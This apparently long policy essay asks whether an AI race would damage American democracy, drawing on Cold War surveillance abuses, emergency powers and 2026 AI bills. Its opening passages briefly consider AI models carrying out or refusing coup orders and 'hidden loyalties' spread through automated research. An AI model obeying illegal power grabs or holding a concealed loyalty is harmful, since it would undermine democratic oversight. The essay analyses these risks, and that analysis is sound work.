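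Human refusal is an unreliable check, however, and many coups have succeeded. In *Seizing Power*, Singh (2014) argues that officers tend to join whichever side they expect to win, so plotters try to make success look inevitable. But they can't be sure this will work, which deters some of them. Machines that reliably obeyed would remove that uncertainty. A thousand copies of one model are likely to make the same choice, unlike the soldiers in a battalion, who have different consciences and fears.

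That uniformity could also protect democracy if every copy refused to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want developers to build in such refusals and independent groups to test them. A model like this might be more dependable than soldiers, who may obey out of fear, but it would have to recognise an illegal order, even one that a lawyer had made to look legal. And if the government could compel the developer to retrain the model, a president could have the refusals removed before attempting a coup.

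### Power in private hands

Power is also concentrated when the state leaves AI companies alone. A few executives decide what the most capable models will do and who may use them. Voters can't remove these executives, and the Bill of Rights mostly restrains the government, not companies. Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, where many of the AI companies are based, argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress already made a mistake with social media by letting technology companies regulate themselves.

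Even a company's own board may not be able to control its chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave. The employees could force his return because the company couldn't work without them. Employees would have less power over a company if AI could do its research, no matter who was in charge.

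Companies also try to shape the rules that would restrain them. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) wrote that a draft law Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and arguably made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

State direction can disperse or concentrate power, depending on what the state is allowed to do. If releasing a model requires the consent of both the company and a regulator, either can block it. But if the government can order the company to build or change a model, the company can no longer refuse, and only the government's consent matters.

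Accountability also depends on which part of the government holds the power. An elected president appoints the members of the Super Intelligence Force, but voters can't judge how those members apply an unpublished framework. Congress could pass a law with public criteria and let companies appeal to a court, which would give more people a chance to object.

### The bills to block dangerous models

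Several bills from the second half of 2026, none of which is law, would give the government similar powers for the sake of safety. A July bill would let it shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Three more comprehensive proposals had followed by December, and each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

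Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which would be an improvement if the criteria became public. Both MONITOR and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act rely on independent organisations to assess models, so the regulator wouldn't be the only judge. In a summary of the July version of FRONTIER, Rep. Trahan (2026) described a new official who would license these organisations and could make only narrow rules, after public notice and comment.

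The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use, not only before release. The government could also require meaningful human oversight of AI development, which would in effect let it ban fully automated research. That would make a hidden loyalty harder to pass on, because people would still be in the laboratory to notice it. The draft's weakness is that the commerce secretary's power to halt a model by emergency order would begin almost immediately, while most other measures would wait 18 months. The secretary might therefore have to use this power before the safety standards were in force.

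None of the three would override stronger state laws, so states could still act if Washington won't. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that, by contrast, would have overridden state AI laws and given Washington the power to block unsafe models.

The Ban Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would require companies to get permits to work on advanced AI. According to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026), a new cabinet secretary would decide what counts as advanced and would have complete access to the companies' systems. The worst offenders could get 20 years in prison. Banning superintelligence would remove the most dangerous thing that someone plotting to take power could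 seize, but the bill would also give a single official great discretion over every frontier developer.

In November Amodei called for a law with mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, called this plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry uses regulation for its own benefit. He has a point, because an established company can afford a licence more easily than a newcomer, and fewer developers would mean fewer that could refuse an order. But that doesn't mean every blocking power helps the leading companies, and Anthropic's leaked draft suggests that the company wanted weaker controls than Congress was already considering. If the rules apply only to the few developers at the frontier, as they mostly would under proposals like this one, smaller companies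 escape most of the cost.

The bills also show that states can direct AI companies for reasons other than racing. A country that wanted to slow AI down would also need some power over its developers. The self-defeat argument is therefore stronger against a power to command or merge companies than against a power to stop a dangerous model for published reasons that a court can review.

The power to block a model's release could still concentrate access. If officials barred a model from the market as too dangerous but continued to use it, the government and the developer would have a system that nobody else could match. A law could prevent this by applying the same safety tests to government use and requiring evaluators to report to Congress when an agency uses a model that the public can't.

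## Cold War warnings about becoming like the Soviet Union

The self-defeat argument is much older than frontier AI. During the Cold War, a diplomat, two presidents and a chief justice warned that the United States could lose its freedoms while defending them against the Soviet Union. Other officials argued that a free country could safely use the enemy's methods, and sometimes had to. The Cold War ended in 1991, so both views can now be compared with what happened.

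### Four warnings

In February 1946, after Stalin called for a rapid military and industrial build-up, the State Department asked George Kennan, its leading Soviet expert in Moscow, for an explanation. He replied with a 5,000-word cable, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *George Kennan and the Long Telegram*. Kennan considered the Soviet leaders fanatically hostile but cautious, and weaker than the West, so he thought the United States could cope with them without a general war.

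The original text of George Kennan's Long Telegram, in the National Security Archive, ends by advising Americans to cling to their "methods and conceptions of human society". Kennan wrote that the greatest danger was that Americans would "become like those with whom we are coping". He didn't name any measure he feared. He compared communism to a parasite that feeds on diseased tissue, so he counted every problem Americans solved at home as a victory over Moscow. He also wanted officials to tell the public more about the Soviet Union, because he blamed "hysterical anti-Sovietism" on ignorance.

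In September 1950, three months into the Korean War, Congress passed the Internal Security Act. It required communist organisations and their "fronts" to register with the government, barred members of registered organisations from working in defence plants, and let the president detain suspected spies and saboteurs in an emergency. President Truman vetoed it, warning that "we will destroy all that we seek to preserve" by sacrificing citizens' liberties in a misguided search for security (Truman Library, 1950). Congress overrode the veto the next day.

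Most of Truman's objections were practical. The Justice, Defense and State Departments and the CIA all opposed the bill. It would have made the government publish a list of its vital defence plants, even secret ones, and the FBI reveal its informants in public hearings. A government board could also have labelled a group a communist front merely because its positions matched communist ones. Truman thought this could happen to a group that campaigned for cheap housing. He also made a version of the hypocrisy argument when he said the law would help communist propagandists discredit American talk of freedom.

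But Truman supported some security measures, and he pointed out with approval that the government already kept communists out of federal jobs and denied them passports. In 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the State Department had no authority to deny passports for that reason, so even a president who saw the danger clearly could be wrong about which measures were acceptable.

Eisenhower gave his warning in his farewell address on 17 January 1961, three days before he left office. According to the transcript in the National Archives' *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he told viewers that the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. He thought a permanent arms industry was necessary but worried that the "military-industrial complex" would gain influence nobody had meant to give it and endanger "our liberties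 or democratic processes".

Eisenhower also feared that federal money would dominate scholars and that a "scientific-technological elite" could capture public policy. The second fear fits frontier AI better, since private investors pay for most of the research.

The last warning had the force of law. Eugene Robel, a member of the Communist Party, was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard. In 1962 the secretary of defense designated the yard a defense facility, which made it a crime for Robel to keep his job. Prosecutors indicted him the next year, although he had worked there for more than ten years, apparently without incident and without hiding his membership.

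In *United States v. Robel* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that part of the Act by six votes to two. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that national defence wasn't an end in itself, because it implied defending the nation's values. He thought it would be ironic to defend the nation by sacrificing freedom of association, one of the liberties that make "the defense of the Nation worthwhile".

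Warren left Congress free to keep dangerous people out of sensitive jobs, but he objected that the Act covered every party member, including those who were inactive, disagreed with the party's illegal aims or did harmless work. In dissent, Justice Byron White thought judges should be wary of overruling Congress on national security, and noted that the rule covered only about one percent of industrial establishments. He quoted James Madison's warning that it is useless to "oppose constitutional barriers to the impulse of self-preservation". Madison thought a frightened nation would break such barriers anyway, and that each breach would become a precedent. Anyone who proposes legal limits on security measures in an AI race has to address Madison's objection.

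### The case for matching the enemy

Paul Nitze gave the fullest official answer to Kennan, whom he succeeded as the State Department's head of policy planning. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, Nitze led the group that wrote the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze’s “Bludgeon”* (2004) describes *NSC 68* as the intellectual basis for a vast military build-up.

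NSC 68, the 1950 policy paper drafted by Paul Nitze's group, said that a free society "is limited in its choice of means", while the Kremlin could do whatever was expedient. It said a free society should use compulsion only against even greater dangers, when the need was clear and the overwhelming majority accepted it as an exception. But it also said that "any measures, covert or overt, violent or non-violent" that frustrated the Kremlin's plans would leave the integrity of the American system intact, provided they suited that purpose and were not so excessive or misdirected that they made Americans "enemies of the people" living under Soviet rule.

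This proviso was meant to protect people under Soviet rule, but the sentence sets no similar limit on what the measures could do to Americans. The requirement of majority support might have protected them, but a majority can't support a secret measure it doesn't know about. *NSC 68* itself was top secret until 1975.

Nitze's group also argued, as some now do in the AI debate, that a totalitarian state could focus on a single project far more easily than a democracy, at least in peacetime. They wrote that the Soviet bomb had shown this. They expected no lasting relief from the crisis until the Soviet system changed, so measures justified by the crisis had no foreseeable end.

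In July 1954 Eisenhower asked General James Doolittle to review the CIA's covert operations. The resulting *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*, by Doolittle, Franke and colleagues, concluded that "there are no rules in such a game". They thought the United States needed a covert service that was, if necessary, "more ruthless" than the enemy's, and had to reconsider its ideas about fair play. They called this a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy", but thought the public might one day have to understand and support it. The report stayed secret until the 1970s.

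Doolittle and colleagues found that agents sent across Soviet borders had obtained negligible information, too little to justify the money spent and lives lost. They recommended much more use of technical methods, such as aerial photography. Two years later, American U-2 aircraft began photographing Soviet bases, and Washington learned a great deal about Soviet forces without becoming more ruthless or restricting Americans' rights.

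### What the government did at home

Nitze's and Doolittle's groups were writing about an enemy abroad, but the government had also been investigating its own employees since March 1947. Truman created the loyalty programme that month, nine days after he asked Congress for money to help Greece and Turkey resist communism. By one common estimate, officials screened more than five million people between 1947 and 1956 under this programme and its successor. Officials dismissed about 2,700 of these people, and about 12,000 resigned.

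Employees often couldn't find out who had accused them. Dorothy Bailey lost her government job in 1949 because unnamed informants had told the FBI she was a communist, which she denied under oath. The board that heard her appeal didn't know who the informants were either. The Supreme Court split four to four on her case in 1951, so her dismissal stood.

Soviet espionage was real. In the Venona project, which began in the 1940s, American codebreakers decrypted Soviet messages that exposed many spies. But after a courier, Elizabeth Bentley, went to the FBI in 1945, Moscow shut down most of its American networks. Much of the danger had therefore passed before the loyalty programme began. In 1950 the head of the programme's review board told senators that it hadn't uncovered a single case of espionage, although it may have discouraged some. The government kept the decrypted messages secret until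 1995, so the public couldn't tell well-founded accusations from false ones.

Secret operations went much further. Most of what is known about them comes from the Church Committee, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church of Idaho that investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. Congress had never before substantially investigated the FBI's domestic intelligence work, according to the committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

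In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", to disrupt the Communist Party. According to the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), one reason was that senior FBI officials thought court decisions had limited what they could do. Memos the Church Committee collected show that the programme spread to the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, to white "hate groups" in 1964 and to Black nationalist groups in 1967. It then expanded to student protesters, and FBI headquarters approved more than 2,000 actions in all before ending the programme in 1971.

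FBI agents sent anonymous letters to break up marriages and get people fired. They falsely labelled members of violent groups as informants, which exposed those members to attack. They also mailed Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with a note that he and his advisers read as a threat to release it unless he killed himself. The FBI had concluded that King might one day abandon the non-violence he preached.

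By December 1953 the CIA was ready to photograph the outside of all the first-class letters it could get from the Post Office in New York. Its officers were already opening some of them, according to the Rockefeller Commission, which President Ford appointed in 1975. By 1973 they had opened nearly 250,000 letters and built a computer index of almost 1.5 million names. One of the letters was addressed to Richard Nixon, then a candidate for president. In 1970 the heads of the CIA and the FBI acknowledged to Nixon, by then president, that opening mail was illegal, but falsely told him that it had stopped.

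From 1947 to 1975 the National Security Agency obtained millions of private telegrams from three telegraph companies. The Army had files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, and the FBI at one point listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. Every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted or encouraged government agencies to supply political intelligence. For example, the FBI gave Lyndon Johnson reports on political activity from its bugs and wiretaps at the 1964 Democratic convention.

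The Church Committee concluded that parts of the government had used tactics "occasionally reminiscent of the tactics of totalitarian regimes". It found that programmes with limited aims, such as catching foreign spies, had repeatedly grown to cover lawful political activity. Tom Huston, a Nixon aide who had sought approval for more illegal surveillance, explained that officials who confused political interests with national security could move from targeting a young man with a bomb to targeting one with a picket sign, and then one with the opposing candidate's bumper sticker. William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether a planned action was legal.

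These operations also did little for security. The Church Committee credited the FBI with exposing foreign agents and preventing some terrorist violence, but said it had done so mostly through focused investigations. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI opened more than 500,000 investigations of people and groups it considered subversive. Their main legal basis was the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government, under which nobody had been prosecuted since 1957. This record fits the second half of premise 2, that fear of a rival produces security measures whether or not they help to win.

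### What the country undid and what it kept

By the late 1970s, Congress, the courts and the agencies had ended or restricted many of these measures, but the agencies and the secrecy system remained.

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Registration of communist organisations | None registered. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled that the government couldn't force individual members to register, and in 1973 the board in charge closed. |
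| Emergency detention | No president used it, and Congress repealed it in 1971. |
| Bans on passports and defence jobs for party members | The Supreme Court struck them down in 1964 and 1967. |
| Loyalty programme | In 1956 the Supreme Court limited summary dismissals to sensitive jobs. Screening continues for security clearances. |
| House Un-American Activities Committee, which questioned suspected communists | In 1957 the Supreme Court limited its questioning, then partly retreated. The House abolished its successor in 1975. |
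| COINTELPRO | The FBI ended it in 1971. In 1976 the attorney general issued guidelines restricting domestic investigations. |
| Mail opening | The FBI stopped in 1966 and the CIA in 1973. |
| Wiretaps without a warrant | In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants in domestic security cases. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 required a special court's approval for most foreign intelligence wiretaps inside the United States. |
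| CIA and National Security Agency | Both remain. Permanent committees of Congress have overseen them since 1976 and 1977. |
| Classification system | It remains. In 2019 about 4.2 million people were eligible to see classified information. |

The registration law failed much as Truman had predicted when he compared it to asking thieves to register with the sheriff. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *McCarran Internal Security Act of 1950*, neither the Communist Party nor any of the 24 other organisations told to register did so. In 1962 Congress also dropped the requirement to publish the list of defence plants, at the defence secretary's request.

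The reforms cut the FBI's open domestic security investigations from more than 20,000 in 1973 to a few hundred by late 1976.

Open measures were easier to reverse than secret ones. Robel knew why the government was prosecuting him and could take his case to the Supreme Court, but the people whose letters the CIA opened didn't know they had anything to challenge. The Church Committee noted this difference between the secret programmes and earlier abuses that the government had carried out openly, such as the wartime internment of Japanese Americans. Courts started cutting back the open measures in the mid-1950s, but most of the secret ones continued until the 1970s.

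Exposure began in March 1971, when burglars broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen files to newspapers. The FBI ended COINTELPRO the next month. In December 1974 the reporter Seymour Hersh revealed that the CIA had been spying on Americans at home, and the Church Committee followed.

Even that investigation left the secrecy system in place. At the agencies' request, the Church Committee deleted three chapters from one volume of its final report, although senators could read the full version. The survival of the CIA and classification is an example of the ratchet effect, in which state powers grow in a crisis and don't fully shrink afterwards. It isn't necessarily damage, since a democracy may need the CIA and some classification.

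### Whether the warnings came true

One view is that the warnings were wrong. The United States outlasted the Soviet Union and remained a democracy, with free elections, independent courts and a critical press. It did not become the "garrison state" that the political scientist Harold Lasswell predicted in 1941, a society permanently organised for war and ruled by specialists in violence. Few Americans would say that the methods of the Cold War made the victory worthless.

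But the country may have avoided that outcome because it heeded the warnings. In *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that Americans' distrust of government power kept the federal government from taxing, directing industry and conscripting people as much as some planners wanted. He thinks this restraint helped the United States win the Cold War because it kept the economy strong and innovative. If he is right, the Cold War is at least a partial example of what Stanger recommends for AI, which is that a democracy compete with an autocracy by staying pluralistic.

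Restraint in economic policy didn't prevent abuses by the police and intelligence agencies, though. Congress overrode Truman's veto within a day. The FBI started COINTELPRO ten years after Kennan's telegram and expanded it for another decade, and the CIA kept opening mail for twelve years after Eisenhower's farewell address. In 1948 Kennan himself helped design the government's secret political operations abroad, and in 1975 he told the Church Committee that they hadn't worked out as he intended.

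Judges and legislators mostly acted on the warnings later, when they faced a particular abuse. In *Robel*, Warren quoted Truman's veto message, seventeen years after Congress had rejected it. In 1975 Church and his colleagues rejected Doolittle's philosophy in their report on CIA plots to kill foreign leaders, and wrote that the country must not adopt the enemy's tactics.

The warnings were right about how the damage would happen, but partly wrong about how far it would go. Tools meant for Soviet agents and their helpers did spread to the government's lawful critics, and civil rights groups under FBI attack lost important freedoms. The FBI investigated the NAACP, the country's largest civil rights organisation, for more than twenty-five years, even though a report in the first year had found that it tended to avoid communists. But most Americans kept their political rights, and the damaged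 institutions recovered enough to investigate and restrain the agencies.

The Cold War therefore supports premise 3, that security measures damage the values at stake, and gives mixed support to premise 4, that the damage lasts. It counts against the conclusion that victory loses its point. But it is only one case, and the recovery depended partly on luck. If the burglars in Pennsylvania had found nothing, COINTELPRO might have lasted much longer.

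### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some supporters of a firm policy towards China still draw on Kennan's Long Telegram. *A Strategy for Winning the Cold War*, Minkoff's essay for the Vandenberg Coalition, a foreign policy advocacy group, lists fidelity to American principles among the telegram's lessons for competing with Beijing. The advice may be sound, but we can't infer from the Cold War that American institutions would recover as well from an AI race.

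An AI race with China could do less damage at home than the Cold War did. The Soviet Union had a loyal party inside the United States, which gave officials a reason to investigate Americans' political beliefs, and China has no such party. But people can still come under suspicion because of their ethnicity or research ties. The Justice Department set up the China Initiative in 2018 to fight economic espionage and ended it in 2022, after several cases against academics had collapsed and critics had accused the programme of bias against people of Chinese descent.

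A more important difference is that Cold War surveillance needed many people. In a sample of domestic intelligence cases, the Church Committee found that 83% involved informants and only 5% involved electronic surveillance. Mail opening was slow too. In 1972, its last full year, CIA officers in New York looked at the outside of about 2.3 million letters but opened only about 8,700 (fewer than one in 250), whereas a language model could read all 2.3 million.

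The informants, clerks and agents were also potential witnesses, and some of them eventually talked to reporters or senators. An agency that used AI would have fewer such witnesses. Kennan, Truman, Eisenhower and Warren all feared that Americans would go along with bad methods, but with AI, an agency could need far fewer people to carry out those methods.

The Cold War also lasted more than four decades, which gave the United States time to correct itself. The courts took seventeen years to strike down the ban on Communists in defence jobs, COINTELPRO ran for fifteen years, and the CIA opened mail for about twenty. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be decisive. If he is right, an AI race could be over before a case like Robel's reached the Supreme Court, and the people who had broken the law might by then control a technology that let them ignore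 the Court's ruling.

A short race would also give abuses less time to spread, provided the government gave up its new powers when the race ended. But if Anthropic is right that the contest with China has no finish line, officials could justify emergency measures for decades, as they did in the Cold War. Courts and legislators, however, would also have more time to stop them.

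## Whether emergency powers are given up when the threat passes

American institutions recovered from much of the damage of the Cold War, but that is one country in one contest. To refute premise 4, that the damage lasts, people who call security measures temporary need the broader claim that democracies usually give up emergency powers once the danger is over.

### Higgs and the ratchet

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs argued that crises were the main reason the US federal government grew so large in the twentieth century. According to the economics site Econlib, the most important in his account were the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each, the government raised taxes, spent more and regulated more. Afterwards it gave up much of the new power but never all of it, so it entered the next crisis with more power than it had before the last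 one.

During the Second World War, US federal spending rose from about 10% of the economy in 1940 to over 40% in 1944, then fell almost all the way back, to about 11% in 1948. But the government also kept tools that spending figures don't show. In 1943, to help pay for the war, Congress made employers withhold income tax from wages, a requirement that remains in place.

In Higgs's explanation, a crisis creates agencies, whose staff look for new work when the old work runs out, and interests, such as contractors and subsidised industries, that lobby to keep what they have gained. People who have lived with a larger government also come to expect one, and when courts approve an emergency measure, the ruling remains as a precedent. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. Justice Robert Jackson warned in dissent that a military order would last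 no longer than the emergency, but that the principle behind the ruling "lies about like a loaded weapon". The Court didn't disown the decision until 2018.

All of these causes could operate in an AI race. An agency set up to guard model weights would want to keep its budget after the race, and the companies that sold it monitoring software would want it to.

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that crises explain so much of government's growth. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2014), he points out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression, yet has one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914. This is a good objection to Higgs's account of government spending, but it applies less to surveillance and secrecy, because voters can choose a welfare state openly and a large pension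 system doesn't threaten elections.

### The missing mechanism

The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the ratchet. Their paper *Accommodating Emergencies* (2003) defends the view that constitutional limits should loosen in an emergency, and the ratchet is one of the main objections to that view. They ask what mechanism would make powers move in only one direction, since the legislators, judges and voters who grant a power when they are frightened can withdraw it when they are calm.

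History gives some support to the view that emergency powers are given up when the threat passes. Americans could criticise their government far more safely in 2000 than in 1918, when a court sentenced the socialist leader Eugene Debs to ten years in prison for a speech against the First World War. If every emergency had permanently reduced Americans' liberties, few of those liberties would have survived the Civil War, two world wars and the Cold War.

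Posner and Vermeule also question whether it is bad for emergency powers to last. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, but asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. An attack may reveal a danger that already existed, in which case the executive had too little power before. In *Emergencies and political change*, a reply to the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, Posner and Vermeule add that upheaval can free a country from institutions that no longer work.

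The agencies and interests Higgs describes can help explain why emergency powers persist, but they don't preserve every power equally well. The people who benefit from a power are often organised, while those it harms may be few, unpopular or unaware of it. This suggests that some powers will shrink after a crisis and others won't, and the historical cases support this.

### Powers that ended

In 1864 the Union army arrested Lambdin Milligan, an Indiana lawyer who opposed the Civil War, and a military commission sentenced him to hang, although Indiana's civilian courts were open. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Supreme Court ruled that the army couldn't try civilians where such courts were working, and Milligan went free. But the war had been over for a year. In 1864, during the fighting, the Court had declined to review the military conviction of another critic, Clement Vallandigham.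 The justices acknowledged the difference in *Milligan*, writing that they could decide the question without passion "now that the public safety is assured".

Britain introduced identity cards in September 1939 for conscription, security and rationing. By 1950 some 39 government agencies were using the records. That December a policeman stopped a motorist, Clarence Willcock, who refused to show his card and was convicted. The senior judge who heard his appeal complained, however, that police were routinely demanding cards under a law passed for wartime security. Churchill's government abolished the cards in February 1952, almost seven years after the war in Europe ended. Part of the system survived because the new National Health Service had taken over the register to keep track of its patients.

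The largest recent case of governments giving up emergency powers followed the Covid-19 pandemic. In early May 2020, 99 countries were in a constitutional state of emergency, according to *State of Emergency*, a 2024 book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt. Within about three years, nearly all the lockdowns, curfews and travel bans had ended. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule in March 2022 under a two-year sunset clause.

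Voters can also take powers back. During India's emergency of 1975 to 1977, Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and amended the constitution to limit judges' power to review emergency declarations. Gandhi then called an election, apparently expecting to win, and lost. The next parliament reversed the amendment.

### Powers that stayed

France declared a state of emergency on the night of the November 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130 people. The emergency let officials confine people to their homes and search houses without a judge's approval. Within weeks, police had used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit. Parliament renewed the emergency six times. It ended on 1 November 2017, but only because a new counter-terrorism law gave officials several of the same powers.

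The new law was milder. A judge had to approve each search, and officials could confine a suspect to a town but not to a house. Its main powers were also due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them to July 2021 and then made them permanent. Researchers at Utrecht University who studied the French, Belgian and German responses found no clear evidence that a full state of emergency had reduced the terrorist threat, so a proven benefit can't be why France kept the powers.

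Israel has been under a declared state of emergency since 19 May 1948, five days after it declared independence. Since the 1990s its parliament has had to renew the declaration at least once a year, and has done so. Israel has faced wars throughout this period, but the emergency also lasts because several laws apply only while one is in force, including a 1957 law for regulating ordinary goods and services. Israel would have to replace those laws before ending the emergency.

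In the United States, a Senate committee found in 1973 that four national emergencies were still in force, the oldest from the banking crisis of 1933. Together they gave the president about 470 special powers. In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act, under which emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them. Presidents renew them almost automatically. By 2025 about 50 were in force, including one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979.

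The Act originally let Congress end an emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling on a different law made that provision unusable. Congress now needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to end one. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed both resolutions. Most of the 50 emergencies are less alarming than they sound because they mainly support sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals.

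The powers that ended in these cases mostly imposed an obvious burden on almost everyone, as lockdowns and identity cards did. The powers that stayed mostly affect small groups, such as terrorism suspects and sanctioned foreigners, or are linked to laws that people want to keep. Similarly, open Cold War measures were easier to reverse than secret ones.

AI security measures would mostly resemble the emergency powers that governments kept. Few voters would campaign against vetting a few thousand laboratory employees, but this vetting does little harm to elections or the press. Automated searches of everyone's data are more worrying, because they affect the whole population without imposing a burden that people notice. Lockdowns did impose such a burden, so their end is poor evidence that a government would give up these searches.

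### Emergencies and democratic decline

Individual cases can't establish how often emergencies do lasting harm. The best-known statistical estimate comes from *Autocratization by Decree* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2020), which studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency.

They described their method in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which reported an earlier estimate of 59%. They measured democracy with ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish research institute that surveys more than 3,000 country experts. They matched the 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down with records of declared emergencies, and adjusted for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When a serious decline coincided with an emergency, the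 democracy went on to collapse 86% of the time.

The 75% is a relative increase. If a democracy had a hypothetical 2% chance of starting to erode in a normal year, an emergency would raise that chance to 3.5%, and most emergencies would still not cause erosion to begin.

The estimate also doesn't establish that emergencies cause democratic decline. A coup attempt or an insurgency can lead to an emergency and also weaken democracy directly, and a leader who already intends to stay in power may declare an emergency to help do so. Statisticians call this a selection problem, because countries that declare emergencies already differ from those that don't. Adjusting for income and inequality doesn't remove the problem, since nobody can measure a leader's intentions. The title of the first version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), likens an emergency to a fever, which is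 a symptom of illness but may also make the patient worse.

A comparative study of South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey describes a more severe form of the problem. Emergencies sped up democratic decline in all five countries, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of the study. Hungary's government, for example, used overlapping emergencies from 2015 onwards, over migration, Covid-19 and the war in Ukraine, and often took powers unrelated to the crisis. But the researchers chose the five countries because their democracies had declined, so the study helps explain how leaders exploit emergencies but can't be used to estimate how often they do. The institute accepts that many democracies have come through emergencies intact.

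Studying natural disasters reduces the problem, since politics doesn't cause hurricanes. Politicians can still exploit them, as Rafael Trujillo did when a hurricane struck the Dominican Republic in 1930, just after he became president. He used it to seize bank accounts and impose martial law, and he ruled for three decades. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, found that basic rights suffer more after a disaster when the constitution makes it easier to call an emergency. They thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. Disasters give better evidence of cause than coups or terrorism do, although a government still chooses whether to declare an emergency after a flood.

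In *When Does Terror Induce a State of Emergency?* (2020), which covered 79 countries, Bjørnskov and Voigt found that emergencies declared after terrorist attacks generally led to substantially more repression. They report in their book that countries take longer to return to their previous condition when an emergency gives the executive more additional power. That finding matters most for an AI race because it suggests that the largest grants of power are also the hardest to reverse.

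Strong legal institutions may not be enough protection. *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2026) found that unlawful pandemic emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that a government bound by more rules has more ways to act unlawfully.

V-Dem's pandemic data are more reassuring. Its researchers rated emergency measures in 144 countries against seven kinds of violation, such as abusive enforcement, limits on the legislature and restrictions on the media. In 2020 they found major violations in nine democracies and moderate ones in 23, while most democracies behaved responsibly. The measures had little immediate effect on countries' overall democracy scores. But the pandemic was an unusually favourable test, because the measures were public, expensive and disliked.

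### How the Patriot Act's deadlines worked

A sunset clause is meant to counter the tendency of emergency powers to persist. Under the clause, a power expires if legislators do nothing, so its supporters need a majority to keep it, instead of its opponents needing one to repeal it.

Congress passed the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It widened the government's powers to wiretap, search and demand records. Because legislators had little time to study it, they set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006, after two short extensions, they made 14 of the 16 permanent.

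The remaining two covered wiretaps that follow a suspect from phone to phone and demands for business records. Congress renewed both several times. The records provision, Section 215, was the legal basis for the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, so its next expiry date, 1 June 2015, gave opponents leverage. The provision lapsed for a day, and Congress restored it only with a ban on bulk collection. Both provisions expired in March 2020, and Congress has not restored them.

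Two of the 16 powers ended, after more than 18 years. The 2005 deadline did little because most legislators still supported the Patriot Act and the public didn't know how the government was using Section 215. The 2015 deadline worked because Snowden had by then told the public how the government was using it.

### The lapse of Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) authorizes the collection of foreigners' communications, which the FBI can search for Americans' messages without a warrant. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that Congress enacted the law in 2008 with an expiry date. Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The programme had nearly 350,000 targets in 2025.

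Those deadlines brought some restraint. In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's internal approval rules for searching Americans' data into law, and a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the FBI's searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The FBI had begun tightening its rules before the law passed, so the law can't be the only cause of the drop.

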